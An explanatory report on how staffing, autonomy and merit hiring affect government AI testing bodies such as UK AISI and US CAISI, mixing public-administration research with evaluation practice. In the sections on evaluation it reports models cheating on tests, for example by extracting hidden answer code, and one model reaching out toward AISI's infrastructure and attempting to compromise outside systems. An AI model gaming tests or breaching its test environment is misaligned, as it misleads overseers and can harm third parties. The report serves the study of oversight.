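# Does government AI oversight depend on independent, merit-based technical staffing?

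## What do merit hiring, autonomy and AI oversight mean?

Since 2023, several governments have set up public bodies to examine the most capable AI systems. Britain opened its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. The US Commerce Department has a testing centre, CAISI, which has changed its name twice, most recently to CAISSI in autumn 2026. The European Commission's AI Office enforces EU rules on general-purpose AI models. *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) counts ten other countries with organisations like AISI, including France and Japan.

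Much of these bodies' work consists of evaluations, which are structured tests of what an AI model can do or how it behaves. They concentrate on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A handful of companies build those models and compete with governments for the people who know how to test them. This raises the question of whether governments can oversee AI competently without hiring staff on merit, paying them enough to stay and protecting them from political interference. Political scientists debated merit, pay and protection in other parts of the state long before frontier models existed, and most of the useful terms come from them.

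### Merit recruitment, patronage and tenure protection

The usual starting point is the German sociologist Max Weber's account of bureaucracy in *Economy and Society*, published posthumously in 1921/22. His account is an "ideal type", a deliberately simplified model against which to compare real organisations. Sager and Rosser (2021), in *Weberian Bureaucracy*, describe its core as a professional, rule-bound and impersonal hierarchy of public servants who hold their posts through merit and have specific competences.

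Job security is part of the same idea. Weber (1922), in the extract *Max Weber on Bureaucracy*, observed that bureaucracies try to give officials secure posts, orderly advancement and provision for old age, and that regular disciplinary procedures remove superiors' power to treat subordinates arbitrarily.

Merit recruitment means choosing public employees by tested skill or qualification, usually in open competition. Patronage means giving or withholding public jobs because of political loyalty or personal connection. Tenure protection means that rules stop politicians from dismissing officials at will. Merit recruitment and tenure protection often occur together, but an agency can have one without the other. For example, it can fill two-year contracts through fair competition, or give lifelong job security to people hired through personal connections.

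*Bureaucratic Structure, Regulatory Quality and Entrepreneurship in a Comparative Perspective* (Nistotskaya and Cingolani, 2014) distinguishes two reasons why either should improve the work. The older reason, long the main argument for a civil service, is expertise. The Pendleton Act of 1883 brought merit hiring and tenure protection into the US federal service to achieve what the political scientist Herbert Kaufman later called "neutral competence", meaning expert work to objective standards, free of personal or party obligations. Merit hiring selects better-qualified people. Tenure then gives them a reason to invest in skills useful only in that job, to learn by doing and to adopt the organisation's goals.

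The newer answer is about incentives, and it would hold even if protected officials were no cleverer than anyone else. Under patronage, or any system where a politician hires and fires at will, officials know who gave them their jobs and who can take them away. A Russian administrator whom Nistotskaya interviewed for earlier research said that the job came from the elected official, and that refusing an order today would mean having no job tomorrow. Merit systems weaken that tie because several people share the power to appoint, so no single politician can claim credit for the hire or credibly threaten dismissal.

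Nistotskaya and Cingolani treat officials' autonomy as a matter of degree. Their scale runs from appointment by a single politician, through panels of politicians, mixed panels of politicians and administrators, and separate civil service commissions, to promotion by seniority, where nobody has any discretion. On this view, Sweden and New Zealand, which recruit officials much as private firms do, can keep them about as autonomous as Denmark does with a classical civil service, because interview boards share the hiring decision. A career for life is therefore not the only way to insulate an official, which matters for an agency that wants researchers for only a few years.

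Nistotskaya and Cingolani acknowledge that officials insulated from political pressure can stall a minister's proper orders as well as resist improper ones. Defenders of merit systems accept this drawback, and they still want politicians to control public policy collectively. They object to individual politicians or narrow factions intervening in day-to-day decisions.

### Capacity and autonomy

An agency can follow good hiring rules and still be bad at its job. In *What Is Governance?*, the Stanford political scientist Fukuyama (2013) builds on this point to propose a way of judging the quality of a state. He defines governance as a government's ability to make and enforce rules and to deliver services, whether or not the government is democratic, and reviews four ways of measuring it.

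The first is procedure. Fukuyama condenses Weber's account into ten conditions, including a clear hierarchy, a defined sphere of competence for each office and selection on technical qualifications. He keeps six as the core of modern bureaucracy and doubts the other four: fixed salaries, the office as sole occupation, the office as a career, and strict discipline and control. He argues that American government would probably not improve if talented people from business or universities could no longer serve temporarily. Strict control also conflicts with civil service protection. His more basic objection is that procedures may not produce results. Knowing that an agency selects on merit doesn't tell us what counts as merit or whether officials' skills will keep up as technology changes, which is harder in AI than in most fields.

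Fukuyama rejects measuring the quality of government by outputs, such as test scores or public health, because too much else affects them. School results, for instance, depend heavily on pupils' families and friends. Judging an AI testing body by whether AI causes harm has the same problem, since the conduct of developers and users matters at least as much as the testers' skill.

Capacity consists of an agency's resources and the professionalism of its staff. Developing countries ran their central banks far better in the early 21st century than before the debt crises of the 1980s, which Fukuyama attributes partly to more professional staff. Bureaucratic autonomy is an agency's freedom to decide how it does its work without case-by-case political direction. An agency has more autonomy when politicians give it fewer and more general instructions. For example, a legislature that only orders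 an advanced strike fighter leaves the procurement office much more freedom than one that also specifies contractors in particular electoral districts.

Fukuyama draws the relation between autonomy and quality as an inverted U, in which quality rises with autonomy up to a point and then falls. At one extreme, detailed rules leave officials no room for judgement. At the other, the agency escapes political control and sets its own goals, as the military did in Imperial Germany before the First World War and in Japan before the Second. The best level of autonomy depends on the agency's capacity. It makes sense to bind incompetent political appointees with rules, but the same rules mostly hinder highly trained professionals, so an agency staffed by professionals works best with more autonomy.

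Since the two measures are separate, an agency can score well on one and badly on the other. Fukuyama argues that in India, the agency that auctioned radio spectrum needed stricter rules after a scandal, while the Hyderabad water authority needed relief from multiple and conflicting political mandates. In AI oversight, a laboratory of excellent testers might need a minister's approval for every report, or a body with strong legal independence might employ nobody able to run a difficult test.

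Fukuyama proposes a framework for measurement but offers no data to test it, and the positions he gives countries such as Nigeria, China and the United States are hypothetical. He also lacks a good way to measure autonomy. Experts surveyed about it may each understand the concept differently, and counting political appointees detects interference in hiring but not interference through contradictory or over-detailed instructions. He warns against grading whole states because agencies within one state differ so much, and cites work that scored more than 300 Brazilian federal agencies separately. This is a reason to assess each AI oversight body separately, whatever the reputation of its country's civil service.

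Autonomy can mean formal or actual independence. Formal independence is written into an agency's legal statute, for example through a fixed term for its head. Actual independence is how far the agency decides in practice without direction from politicians or the firms it oversees. CAISI sits in the Commerce Department, but its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to two former officials cited in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News. Such an arrangement can change who directs an agency without changing its place on the organisation chart.

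### Testing institutes and regulators

"Oversight" covers two different jobs, testing and regulation. A testing institute evaluates models, publishes its findings or passes them on, and gives advice. A regulator can demand information and impose penalties. If a company declines to hand over a model, an institute can ask again or complain to ministers, whereas a regulator with the right powers can penalize the company.

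AISI is a testing institute. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, stated that it "is not a regulator", would not declare any AI system safe and would take no responsibility for decisions to release one. Its original tasks were to evaluate advanced models, do basic safety research and pass information between companies, governments and the public. The institute still described itself as a research organisation within a government department on the web page of de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). CAISI is also a testing institute. *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, a web page of NIST, the standards agency that houses it, lists its remit as making voluntary agreements with developers, leading unclassified evaluations of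 national security risks and helping industry to develop voluntary standards. It has access to models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release under agreements that NIST announced in 2026. Of the three bodies, only the AI Office is a regulator. Under the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, the Commission can require documents from the developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself and fine developers who break the rules.

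An institute without legal powers has little to offer except findings that people believe, so it could achieve almost nothing with weak staff. A regulator with weak staff could still fine a company for a missing document, but it might not be able to tell when a complete and well-written document was wrong. Legal powers may therefore make technical skill less necessary for some tasks and more necessary for others.

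### Four claims and their rivals

The idea that AI oversight depends on independent, merit-based technical staffing combines at least four claims, and evidence for one is not evidence for the rest.

1. Oversight needs scarce technical skill.
2. Merit hiring supplies that skill.
3. Insulation from politicians and companies keeps findings honest.
4. The skill must sit inside government.

The claim about scarce skill would be false if any competent official could test models by following a manual. AISI's founding paper gives one reason to doubt this. In it, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology described an "evaluation-capability gap", meaning that evaluators can underestimate what a system is able to do. Test results therefore depend heavily on elicitation, the work of getting a model to show its full ability. An unskilled team may fail to find a dangerous ability that the model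 has.

Even if the skill is scarce, merit hiring may not secure it. A fair competition is of little use if the salary deters everyone who could do the job, or if the selection panel can't recognise a good candidate. An agency head who offers posts directly to the best researchers in the field is choosing by skill, which is central to merit recruitment, but without the open competition that normally guards against favouritism. Whether that counts as a merit system depends on who checks the choices.

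The case for insulation rests on incentives. A tester whose job depends on a minister, or who hopes to work next for the company under test, has a reason to soften bad news. Nistotskaya and Cingolani developed their version of this argument to explain why entrepreneurs invest where officials are visibly independent of individual politicians, and they report better regulation and more new firms in countries with more merit hiring. The analogy to AI is reasonable, since companies, the public and foreign governments also have to decide whether to trust a finding, but it needs evidence from agencies whose work is more like testing.

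Governments could buy technical skill from universities, non-profit groups or private auditors rather than hire it. AISI's founding paper gives one argument against relying on them entirely, which is that evaluations that bear on national security require very sensitive knowledge only governments can use. It also describes AISI running some evaluations with outside organisations, so even AISI's founders did not think all the skill had to be in-house.

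The first of three rival explanations is legal powers. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in the UK's arrangements. They include the lack of statutory powers for access to models, mandatory incident reporting and a power to stop, none of which better recruitment would provide.

Access to models is the second, and an agency can lack it even when its staff are excellent. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that AISI cannot compel companies to share models. In September 2026 the White House asked the leading AI companies to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies finished their own reviews, and AISI lost early access for 17 days. The quality of its staff does not explain the loss. Cavanaugh and Camilleri, who are writing opinion and think well of AISI, still call its technical staff "its most critical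 asset".

The third is budget. CAISI receives $10 million a year, which according to ABC News is about one-eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, AISI. If AISI turns out to do better work, money could be the reason. But budget is hard to treat as a fully separate explanation from staffing, because salaries come out of it, and Fukuyama counts resources and professional staff together as capacity. A well-funded agency that hires badly, or a poorly funded one that hires well, would separate the two.

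"Depends" can also have a strong or a weak meaning. The strong claim is that no body can oversee AI competently without independent, merit-based staffing, and a single clear counterexample would refute it. The weak claim is that such staffing improves oversight when powers, access and money stay the same. This is easier to believe, but it leaves open how much oversight improves and whether a government would gain more by working on legislation instead.

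## What skills does testing a frontier AI system take?

Evaluators publish a good deal about their methods and mistakes, so it is fairly easy to check whether oversight needs scarce technical skill. If a government wants to know whether a new frontier model could help criminals break into company networks, its testers have to design tasks that measure this, get access to the model, get it to perform at its full ability, check the results and explain them to a minister.

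### Choosing the threat and building the tasks

A minister's worry, such as whether a model is a danger to business, is usually too broad to test. Testers have to turn it into a specific question, such as whether the model, working alone, can get from an ordinary employee's account to the payroll server. Only people who know how real attacks happen can do this well, so the team needs security specialists as well as machine learning researchers. Testing for other threats takes other expertise. IFP, a Washington think tank that estimated the cost of CAISI's work, expects CAISI to develop tests on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons jointly with departments that have the relevant specialists. A team without such knowledge is likely to measure whatever is easy to score, such as answers to a quiz about hacking, and a model could do well on the quiz but still be little use to a criminal.

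The testers then build the tasks. In UK AISI's cyber tasks, the model must exploit security weaknesses or reverse-engineer programs to find a "flag", a sequence of letters and numbers hidden in a simulated computer environment. Building such tasks takes software engineering skill and a habit of looking for ways the model could cheat.

Even experienced teams make mistakes with test tasks. CyberScoop reported that AISI once accidentally gave a model a misconfigured task that was impossible to solve. The model tried so persistently to cheat that it ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's infrastructure, which set off a security alert. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, dropped 15 of its 170 tasks and revised another 53 for *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), generally because the descriptions were confusing, the scoring had errors or models could exploit a loophole. A less careful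 team would take a model's failure on a broken task as evidence that the model was harmless.

### Access, computing power and isolation

What testers can learn about a model depends on the kind of access they have. Public versions of models refuse many harmful requests, so a team that tests only the public version can mistake a refusal for an inability. For its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received the final model, a "railfree" version (apparently one without the usual safeguards) and the raw chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers.

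METR (2026) had less to work with when it assessed Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1. It had access for 10 business days, ran a few tests and relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. Someone on such a team has to know what to ask the company for and how far to trust the numbers it supplies.

Some tests also require the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. For those tests, the government must host the model on its own computers. *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a 2025 policy memo from the Federation of American Scientists, cites an estimate that 128 to 512 advanced chips would be enough for such work, far fewer than training takes. Security is harder, because a foreign state might try to steal the weights. The memo accordingly proposes placing 25–35% of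 posts in security operations, a category that includes attacking models to find their weaknesses.

Testers also have to keep the model inside the test environment, because a team that can't isolate its tests may cause the kind of harm it set out to measure. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that AISI documented 19 actions by GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Mythos 5 in a series of incidents in which models tried, sometimes successfully, to compromise other organisations' systems.

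### Elicitation and false assurance

Suppose the team has built 50 network-intrusion tasks, and ministers have agreed to treat any model that solves at least 20 as a serious risk. The numbers in this example are invented. The team tests one model in three ways.

| Set-up | Tasks solved, out of 50 (invented) | Against the threshold of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt, one attempt | 4 | Well below |
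| Command line and hacking tools, one attempt | 13 | Below |
| Same tools, ten attempts at each task | 31 | Well above |

A team that used only a plain prompt would report that the model solved 8% of the tasks and was safely under the threshold. A criminal with ordinary tools and some patience would get the same model to solve 62%. The team's score would be accurate, but it would mislead the minister about the model's risk.

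Repeated attempts matter because they raise a model's chance of solving a task at least once. If the model has a probability *p* of solving the task on each try, and the tries are independent, its chance of at least one success in *k* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. Over ten tries, a 10% chance per try gives about a 65% chance of at least one success, and a 2% chance per try gives about 18%.

Whether ten attempts are a fair test depends on the threat. Someone with a stolen file at home can try to unlock it all night, but an intruder whose first failure triggers an alarm may get only one attempt. Testers eliciting a model's capabilities therefore need to understand the attack as well as the model.

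METR found a much smaller gap in a real comparison. It measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes in half of its attempts. In *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR ran the same models on the same tasks in two test set-ups, its own Vivaria and AISI's Inspect. The time horizon of GPT-4o was 9.2 minutes in Vivaria and 6.0 in Inspect, and that of OpenAI's o3 was 94 minutes in Vivaria and 78 in Inspect. Both models had significantly higher task scores in Vivaria, and METR concluded that Vivaria had elicited slightly stronger performance.

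The horizons' margins of error overlap heavily, though, and the difference nearly vanished on METR's enlarged set of tasks, where o3's horizon was 116 minutes with one set-up and 119 with the other. Competent engineers built both set-ups, so the comparison shows that results can depend on the set-up, but not how much a weak team would miss. IFP plausibly argues that evaluators must experiment to find the most effective set-up, but METR's figures don't establish a gap anywhere near as large as the invented one.

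### Reading transcripts

Published results vary with how testers treat cheating. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test or using forbidden strategies instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same way. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

METR normally marks cheating attempts as failures, which put the model's time horizon at 11.3 hours. Leaving those attempts out gave 71 hours, with a margin of error from 13 to 11,400 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR regarded none of the three as a robust measurement. A team that looked only at the automatic scores would have accepted the highest figure, which is more than twenty times the result from METR's standard method.

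Every frontier model that UK AISI examined for cheating in its cyber tests tried to cheat, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. The rate of attempts ranged from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. AISI staff read transcripts by hand for all the capability evaluations they publish, but AISI states only that, to the best of its knowledge, no model cheated undetected in its results.

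Evaluators who read a model's reasoning also catch results that understate its ability, such as a failure caused by a faulty question. IFP describes evaluators reading hundreds of pages of this reasoning to tell whether the model solved a problem properly, tried every possible answer or failed because the question was flawed. This takes patience and enough expertise to recognise a real solution.

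### Comparing with people and writing the finding

A score of 31 out of 50 means little to a minister without a comparison. METR compares AI models against the time human experts need for the same tasks. It fits an S-shaped curve that predicts a model's chance of success from that time, then finds the task length at which the chance is 50%. This requires statisticians to fit the curve, and specialists willing to spend days on test problems. As of January 2026, METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and used estimates for the rest. Timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours and could easily cost over $1 million, according to *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, an essay on the forum LessWrong.

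Small statistical choices change estimates of a model's ability. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that fixing one mistake in the curve-fitting lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20%. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the human timings and found that including people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error as large as the normal spread between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 either way. The estimated speed of improvement changed by less than 10% in every variation. This is a problem for governments because whether a model has crossed a threshold depends on its level of ability, which is less certain than its speed of improvement.

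Someone must then write the finding. IFP complains that briefings to US policymakers are infrequent and tend to be "high-level and sanitized." Given the invented figures, a poor finding would read: "We found no evidence of serious risk with a standard prompt." A useful one would read: "With common hacking tools and ten attempts per task, the model solved 31 of 50 intrusion tasks, above the agreed threshold. A more skilled attacker could probably get more from it."

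METR's (2026) summary on Claude Mythos 5.2 has some of the same strengths. It called the model a substantial step up on tasks with checkable answers, gave the main evidence for this and marked its next conclusion as uncertain. Writers also have to tell readers which evidence they can't disclose. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

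### How quickly the required skill changes

METR's tasks quickly became less useful for measuring the latest AI models in 2026. In January, METR doubled the number of its tasks that would take a person eight hours or more, and acknowledged that the latest models already failed relatively few of its tasks. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not set an upper limit on the model's ability. It said it would need more hard tasks to set that limit by testing alone.

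In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR had added tasks that would take people far longer than its original ones, and found that some abilities were still improving exponentially. But programs can't check the answers in much of AI research, so METR also tested models on work that depends on judgement. The models designed new AI evaluations for METR's researchers to grade, and scored philosophical arguments. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such work to remain difficult to establish.

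In early 2025 a tester could do a lot with automatically graded coding problems, but judging a model's research plan takes someone close to a researcher. IFP's staffing estimate assumes that a set of tests can run for many years without major updates, freeing its builders for other work. That looks optimistic for tests of software and research ability, given METR's experience over the year, though it may hold for narrower questions. The change in required skills also illustrates Fukuyama's doubt about merit procedures, since selecting people by tested skill helps only while the selection test still matches the job.

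### What AISI and CAISI ask of applicants

Recent job notices show how the two institutes recruit for these skills. UK AISI's *Misuse Red Team* notice, with a September 2026 deadline, is for people who attack models' safeguards and automate those attacks. UK AISI's *Research Engineer/Research Scientist* notice, from June, is for a team that studies whether evaluations stay reliable when models can detect a test or hide their reasoning. The job CAISI advertises on its Frontier Assessment team is broader and covers running evaluations of US and foreign models, building the evaluation software, tracking AI progress and international competition, and briefing officials.

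AISI's red team and transparency team differ more in their entry requirements than in their duties. For the red team, AISI looks for hands-on research with large language models, good research code and peer-reviewed publications at leading machine learning venues, though it doesn't expect one person to have everything on its list. Research scientists on the transparency team must be able to spot flawed arguments and "poke holes in safety claims". Candidates for both teams can expect a technical assessment and a research interview.

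CAISI requires all applicants to have computing-related experience that demonstrates attention to detail, customer service, oral communication and problem solving. Applicants at the lower of its two grades also need a year of specialised experience, which includes technical understanding of machine learning or software engineering, and either AI research or building software systems. The higher grade requires advanced expertise and experience of leading technical teams. Neither institute asks for a degree, and CAISI doesn't count education towards qualification.

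CAISI's four competencies are formal minimums based on government-wide standards, and applicants must also answer questions about their technical qualifications, so the list alone does not show that CAISI hires weaker people. But CAISI reviews résumés of no more than two pages, and the notice describes no technical test. Because CAISI is using a fast-track hiring power, its personnel office passes everyone who meets the minimum to the selecting official without ranking them. Hiring good evaluators therefore depends heavily on whether that official can recognise them.

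### Do AI tools reduce the need for evaluators?

An evaluator with AI tools can probably cover much more ground than one could in 2024. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* credits an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning with detecting many cases of cheating and helping to establish that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. People would otherwise have had to do that reading. AI also wrote practically all of the code for ErnestScribbler's reanalysis of METR's data, and AISI's red team uses language models to automate attacks on other models.

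People who use the tools also need more skills. Applicants to AISI's transparency team must be able to "build, supervise and orchestrate AI agents" while verifying the quality of the work, a requirement that CAISI's notice doesn't include. Checking matters because models cheat in around a tenth of test runs and, as CyberScoop reported from AISI's research, sometimes justify the cheating to users. AISI still has people read the transcripts behind its published capability results.

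Designing tests has been harder to hand over to AI models. Newsroom America reported that METR's staff judged none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, but also that METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at evaluation design, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. These results are hard to reconcile without knowing where METR set the bar, but they suggest that models are close to doing this work passably.

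None of these sources measures how many evaluators an institute could do without. METR already delays or skips testing some releases because of "limited capacity", according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, so time saved on reading may go into testing more models. For now, AI tools seem more likely to take over routine coding and first readings than to replace the people who choose the threat, design the tasks and decide whether to believe the result. A government could perhaps manage with fewer junior testers, but it would still need senior ones, who are harder to hire. This could change quickly if models improve at evaluation design as much in the next year as they did in the last.

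## Do countries with merit hiring regulate better?

AI testing bodies are too few and too new for anyone to compare merit hiring with patronage among them. Political scientists and sociologists have instead compared whole countries, and most of these studies link hiring officials on merit to faster growth, less corruption or better regulation. It is much harder to show that merit hiring causes these outcomes, because countries that hire on merit differ from the rest in many other ways.

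### Growth and the core economic agencies

*Bureaucracy and Growth* (Evans and Rauch, 1999) was an early systematic attempt to compare how countries hire, retain and pay officials. Between 1993 and 1996, Evans and Rauch collected questionnaires from 126 experts on the bureaucracies of 35 developing countries. The experts named the four agencies with the most power over economic policy and answered mostly factual questions about them, such as what share of senior officials had entered by examination, how long they usually stayed, and how their pay compared with private managers' pay. Evans and Rauch combined ten items into a "Weberianness" scale, on which Kenya scored lowest, at 1, and Singapore highest, at 13.5.

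They then used regression, a statistical method that estimates how an outcome varies with one factor while other measured factors, called controls, stay the same. The outcome was growth in income per person from 1970 to 1990, and the controls were income and average schooling in 1965. Each extra point on the scale was associated with about 16 percentage points more growth over the 20 years. For a country whose income would otherwise have grown by 50%, that is a rise in annual growth from about 2.1% to 2.6%.

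This is a large effect, but the scale mixes merit hiring with long careers, pay and prestige, and only two of its ten items concern examinations. *Bureaucratic Structure and Bureaucratic Performance in Less Developed Countries* (Rauch and Evans, 1999) compared each component separately with ratings of bureaucratic performance. It found that merit recruitment mattered most, followed by internal promotion and career stability, but it could not clearly establish that competitive salaries mattered.

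The growth result also depends heavily on Hong Kong, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan, which had some of the highest scores and the fastest growth. When Evans and Rauch controlled for being one of these four, the standardised effect of the scale fell from 0.62 to 0.25. The effect was still statistically significant, but it no longer was once they also controlled for Africa and Latin America. They call this an extremely stringent test because the three regions make up more than half of their sample. That is a fair defence, but it leaves open whether the East Asian economies grew because of their bureaucracies or because of something else they shared.

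### Corruption and the salary result

Dahlström, Lapuente and Teorell (2012), in *The Merit of Meritocratization*, asked which features of a bureaucracy reduce corruption. They surveyed 520 experts on 52 countries, mostly Western or post-communist. They measured corruption with the World Bank's 2008 control of corruption index, which combines perceptions from 19 sources. They controlled mainly for income, constraints on the executive, Protestantism, press freedom, the share of women in parliament, and region.

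Countries that scored one point higher for merit recruitment, on a seven-point scale, had about a quarter of a standard deviation less corruption. (A standard deviation measures the typical spread between countries.) Once the analysis included merit recruitment, no other feature of the bureaucracy had a significant effect in reducing corruption. Those other features included internal promotion, lifelong careers, formal examinations and special employment laws for officials.

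Competitive salaries had no significant effect either. The estimate was −0.01, with a margin of error of about 0.1 either way, so a large effect of pay on corruption is unlikely in these data. The estimate for lifelong careers was less precise, so their effect could still be moderate in either direction.

Dahlström and colleagues explain the pattern by a separation of interests. They argue that officials hired on merit answer to professional peers while politicians answer to voters, so each group can gain by exposing the other, which makes collusion harder. This does not require merit hires to be more honest or more able than political appointees. In Marbella in Spain, a mayor who had replaced professional officials with his own appointees presided over a corruption network worth hundreds of millions of euros. On the Swedish island of Gotland, a governor had to resign after a professional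 official on her staff exposed her decision to let an important businessman build on a protected shore.

Dahlström and colleagues tested whether better pay makes officials less tempted by bribes. Their salary result can't settle whether an AI testing body pays enough to attract qualified applicants, because they studied corruption across whole public sectors. Their finding on careers is more useful here. If lifelong employment adds little protection against corruption once hiring is on merit, an agency that employs researchers for a few years at a time isn't obviously giving up much.

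### Regulatory quality and new firms

Regulatory quality means how well a government makes and applies rules. Nistotskaya and Cingolani, whose theory of officials' incentives came up earlier, tested directly whether merit hiring is linked to regulatory quality in the version of their study published in 2016. Their merit score comes from a survey of 1,053 experts, conducted between 2008 and 2011 by the Quality of Government Institute at the University of Gothenburg. The experts rated how often, in public sector recruitment, "the skills and merits of the applicants decide who gets the job", from 1 (hardly ever) to 7 (almost always). Nistotskaya and Cingolani averaged the answers for each country and kept the 107 countries with at least three experts, though gaps in other data left fewer in each regression.

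Their main outcome was the World Bank's Regulatory Quality index for 2010–2011. It measures perceptions of a government's ability to make and implement sound policies and regulations that help the private sector to develop. They added controls in three steps:

- With a control only for the complexity of the economy, one extra point of merit went with 0.33 more on the index, across 87 countries.
- With further controls for checks on the executive, British legal origin and the size of government, the figure was 0.30, across 85 countries.
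- With income in 1970 and recent growth added as well, it was 0.23, across 61 countries.

All three estimates are statistically significant. The fall to 0.23 suggests that wealth explains part of the original association, although the loss of 24 countries from the sample may also have changed the result.

The index has a standard deviation of about 1 across countries, so the coefficients are fairly easy to interpret. A half-point rise in a country's merit hiring score would mean that half the experts rate it one point higher. A full-point rise would mean that every expert does, which would be a substantial reform. A four-point rise, such as from 2 to 6, would turn a patronage system into one of the world's more meritocratic ones, and few countries could do that within a generation. For a country that starts in the middle of the world ranking, the table shows each change multiplied by the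 lowest and highest coefficients and converted to a percentile, assuming that country scores follow a bell curve.

| Rise in merit score | Predicted gain (coefficient 0.23) | New percentile | Predicted gain (coefficient 0.33) | New percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.12 | 55th | 0.17 | 57th |
| 1 | 0.23 | 59th | 0.33 | 63rd |
| 4 | 0.92 | 82nd | 1.32 | 91st |

If the whole association were causal, a realistic reform would therefore move an average country from the 50th percentile to between the 55th and the 63rd. That gain is worthwhile but too small to turn a poor regulator into an excellent one. The margin of error on the 0.23 is about 0.1 either way.

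Nistotskaya and Cingolani also used the World Bank's Doing Business ranking, which ranks countries by how easily local firms can operate. With all the controls, one more point of merit was associated with a ranking about 7.5 places higher, but this was significant only at the looser 10% level. They found a stronger link with new company registrations. One more point of merit was associated with roughly 45% more new companies per head (assuming they used natural logarithms), even after they controlled for the quality of business regulation. They take this to show that merit hiring encourages entrepreneurs directly as well as through better rules.

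The evidence on tenure protection is weaker. No survey covered it for enough countries, so Nistotskaya and Cingolani used the turnover of central bank governors as a stand-in. Their index takes the number of governors who left on schedule over the previous 20 years, subtracts the number who left early, and divides by the total number of departures plus one. A country with three scheduled departures and one early one scores (3 − 1) / (1 + 4) = 0.4. They then compared each country with itself in other years.

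On its own, tenure protection had no significant link with regulatory quality across 116 countries (an estimate of 0.05). The estimate rose to 0.22 and became significant when a control for the size of government was added, probably because the number of observations fell from 1,306 to 801 at the same step, so the two estimates describe different sets of countries and years. The paper instead infers a strong association between tenure protection and government size, but government size had an estimated effect of about zero, so controlling for it could hardly have quadrupled the tenure estimate. Even if 0.22 is correct, moving from two early departures in four to one in four would predict a gain in regulatory quality of only 0.4 × 0.22, or about 0.09.

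Nistotskaya and Cingolani concede that treating central bankers as representative of other officials is a strong assumption. They argue that politicians who dismiss people early from such a visible post probably do so in less visible offices too. That is plausible, but a government may protect its central bank because investors are watching and still dismiss other officials freely.

### Competence or impartiality?

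Merit hiring could improve regulation through either expertise or incentives. The difference matters for AI oversight because, if expertise is all a government needs, it could hire able people on any terms. Kolvani and Nistotskaya tried to separate the two mechanisms, which they call competence and impartiality, in *On mechanisms of meritocratic recruitment* (*Journal of Institutional Economics*, 2025).

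Nistotskaya and Cingolani trace officials' competence to three parts of the hiring process. A formal, public vacancy notice widens the pool of applicants, criteria set in advance make assessments consistent, and a panel offsets some of its members' individual biases. They attribute impartiality to officials' weaker ties to any single politician. Their American example is the Keating scandal, in which five senators demanded special treatment for a major donor's business and four fairly junior civil servants resisted by pointing to standard procedures. Officials hired through patronage would have had less reason to follow those procedures.

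Kolvani and Nistotskaya used mediation analysis, which splits an overall association into the routes by which it might work. They analysed 137 countries from 2006 to 2019, with the rate of new company registrations as the outcome. The method takes three equations:

- One estimates how much competence rises with merit hiring (*a*₁ = 1.116).
- Another estimates how much impartiality rises with merit hiring (*a*₂ = 2.966).
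- A third estimates how much new registrations rise with competence (*b*₁ = 0.299), with impartiality (*b*₂ = 0.209), and with merit hiring itself when competence and impartiality stay the same (*c*′ = 0.099).

The effect of merit hiring on registrations through competence is *a*₁ × *b*₁, or 0.334. The coefficients are multiplied because merit hiring has to raise competence and competence has to raise registrations. The effect through impartiality is *a*₂ × *b*₂, or 0.620. Adding *c*′, which covers every other route, gives a total effect of 1.053. Competence therefore accounts for about 32% of the total and impartiality for about 59%.

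These shares are fragile. The merit and impartiality scores in the main analysis come from V-Dem, a large survey of democracy experts, and Kolvani and Nistotskaya worried that these experts might rate democratic countries too generously. So they repeated the analysis with ratings from public administration experts, which were available for only 100 countries at two points in time.

| Route from merit hiring to new firms | Democracy experts' ratings | Share of total | Administration experts' ratings | Share of total |
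|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | 0.334 | 32% | 0.139 | 9% |
| Impartiality | 0.620 | 59% | 0.434 | 29% |
| All other routes | 0.099 | 9% | 0.906 | 61% |
| Total | 1.053 | 100% | 1.478 | 100% |

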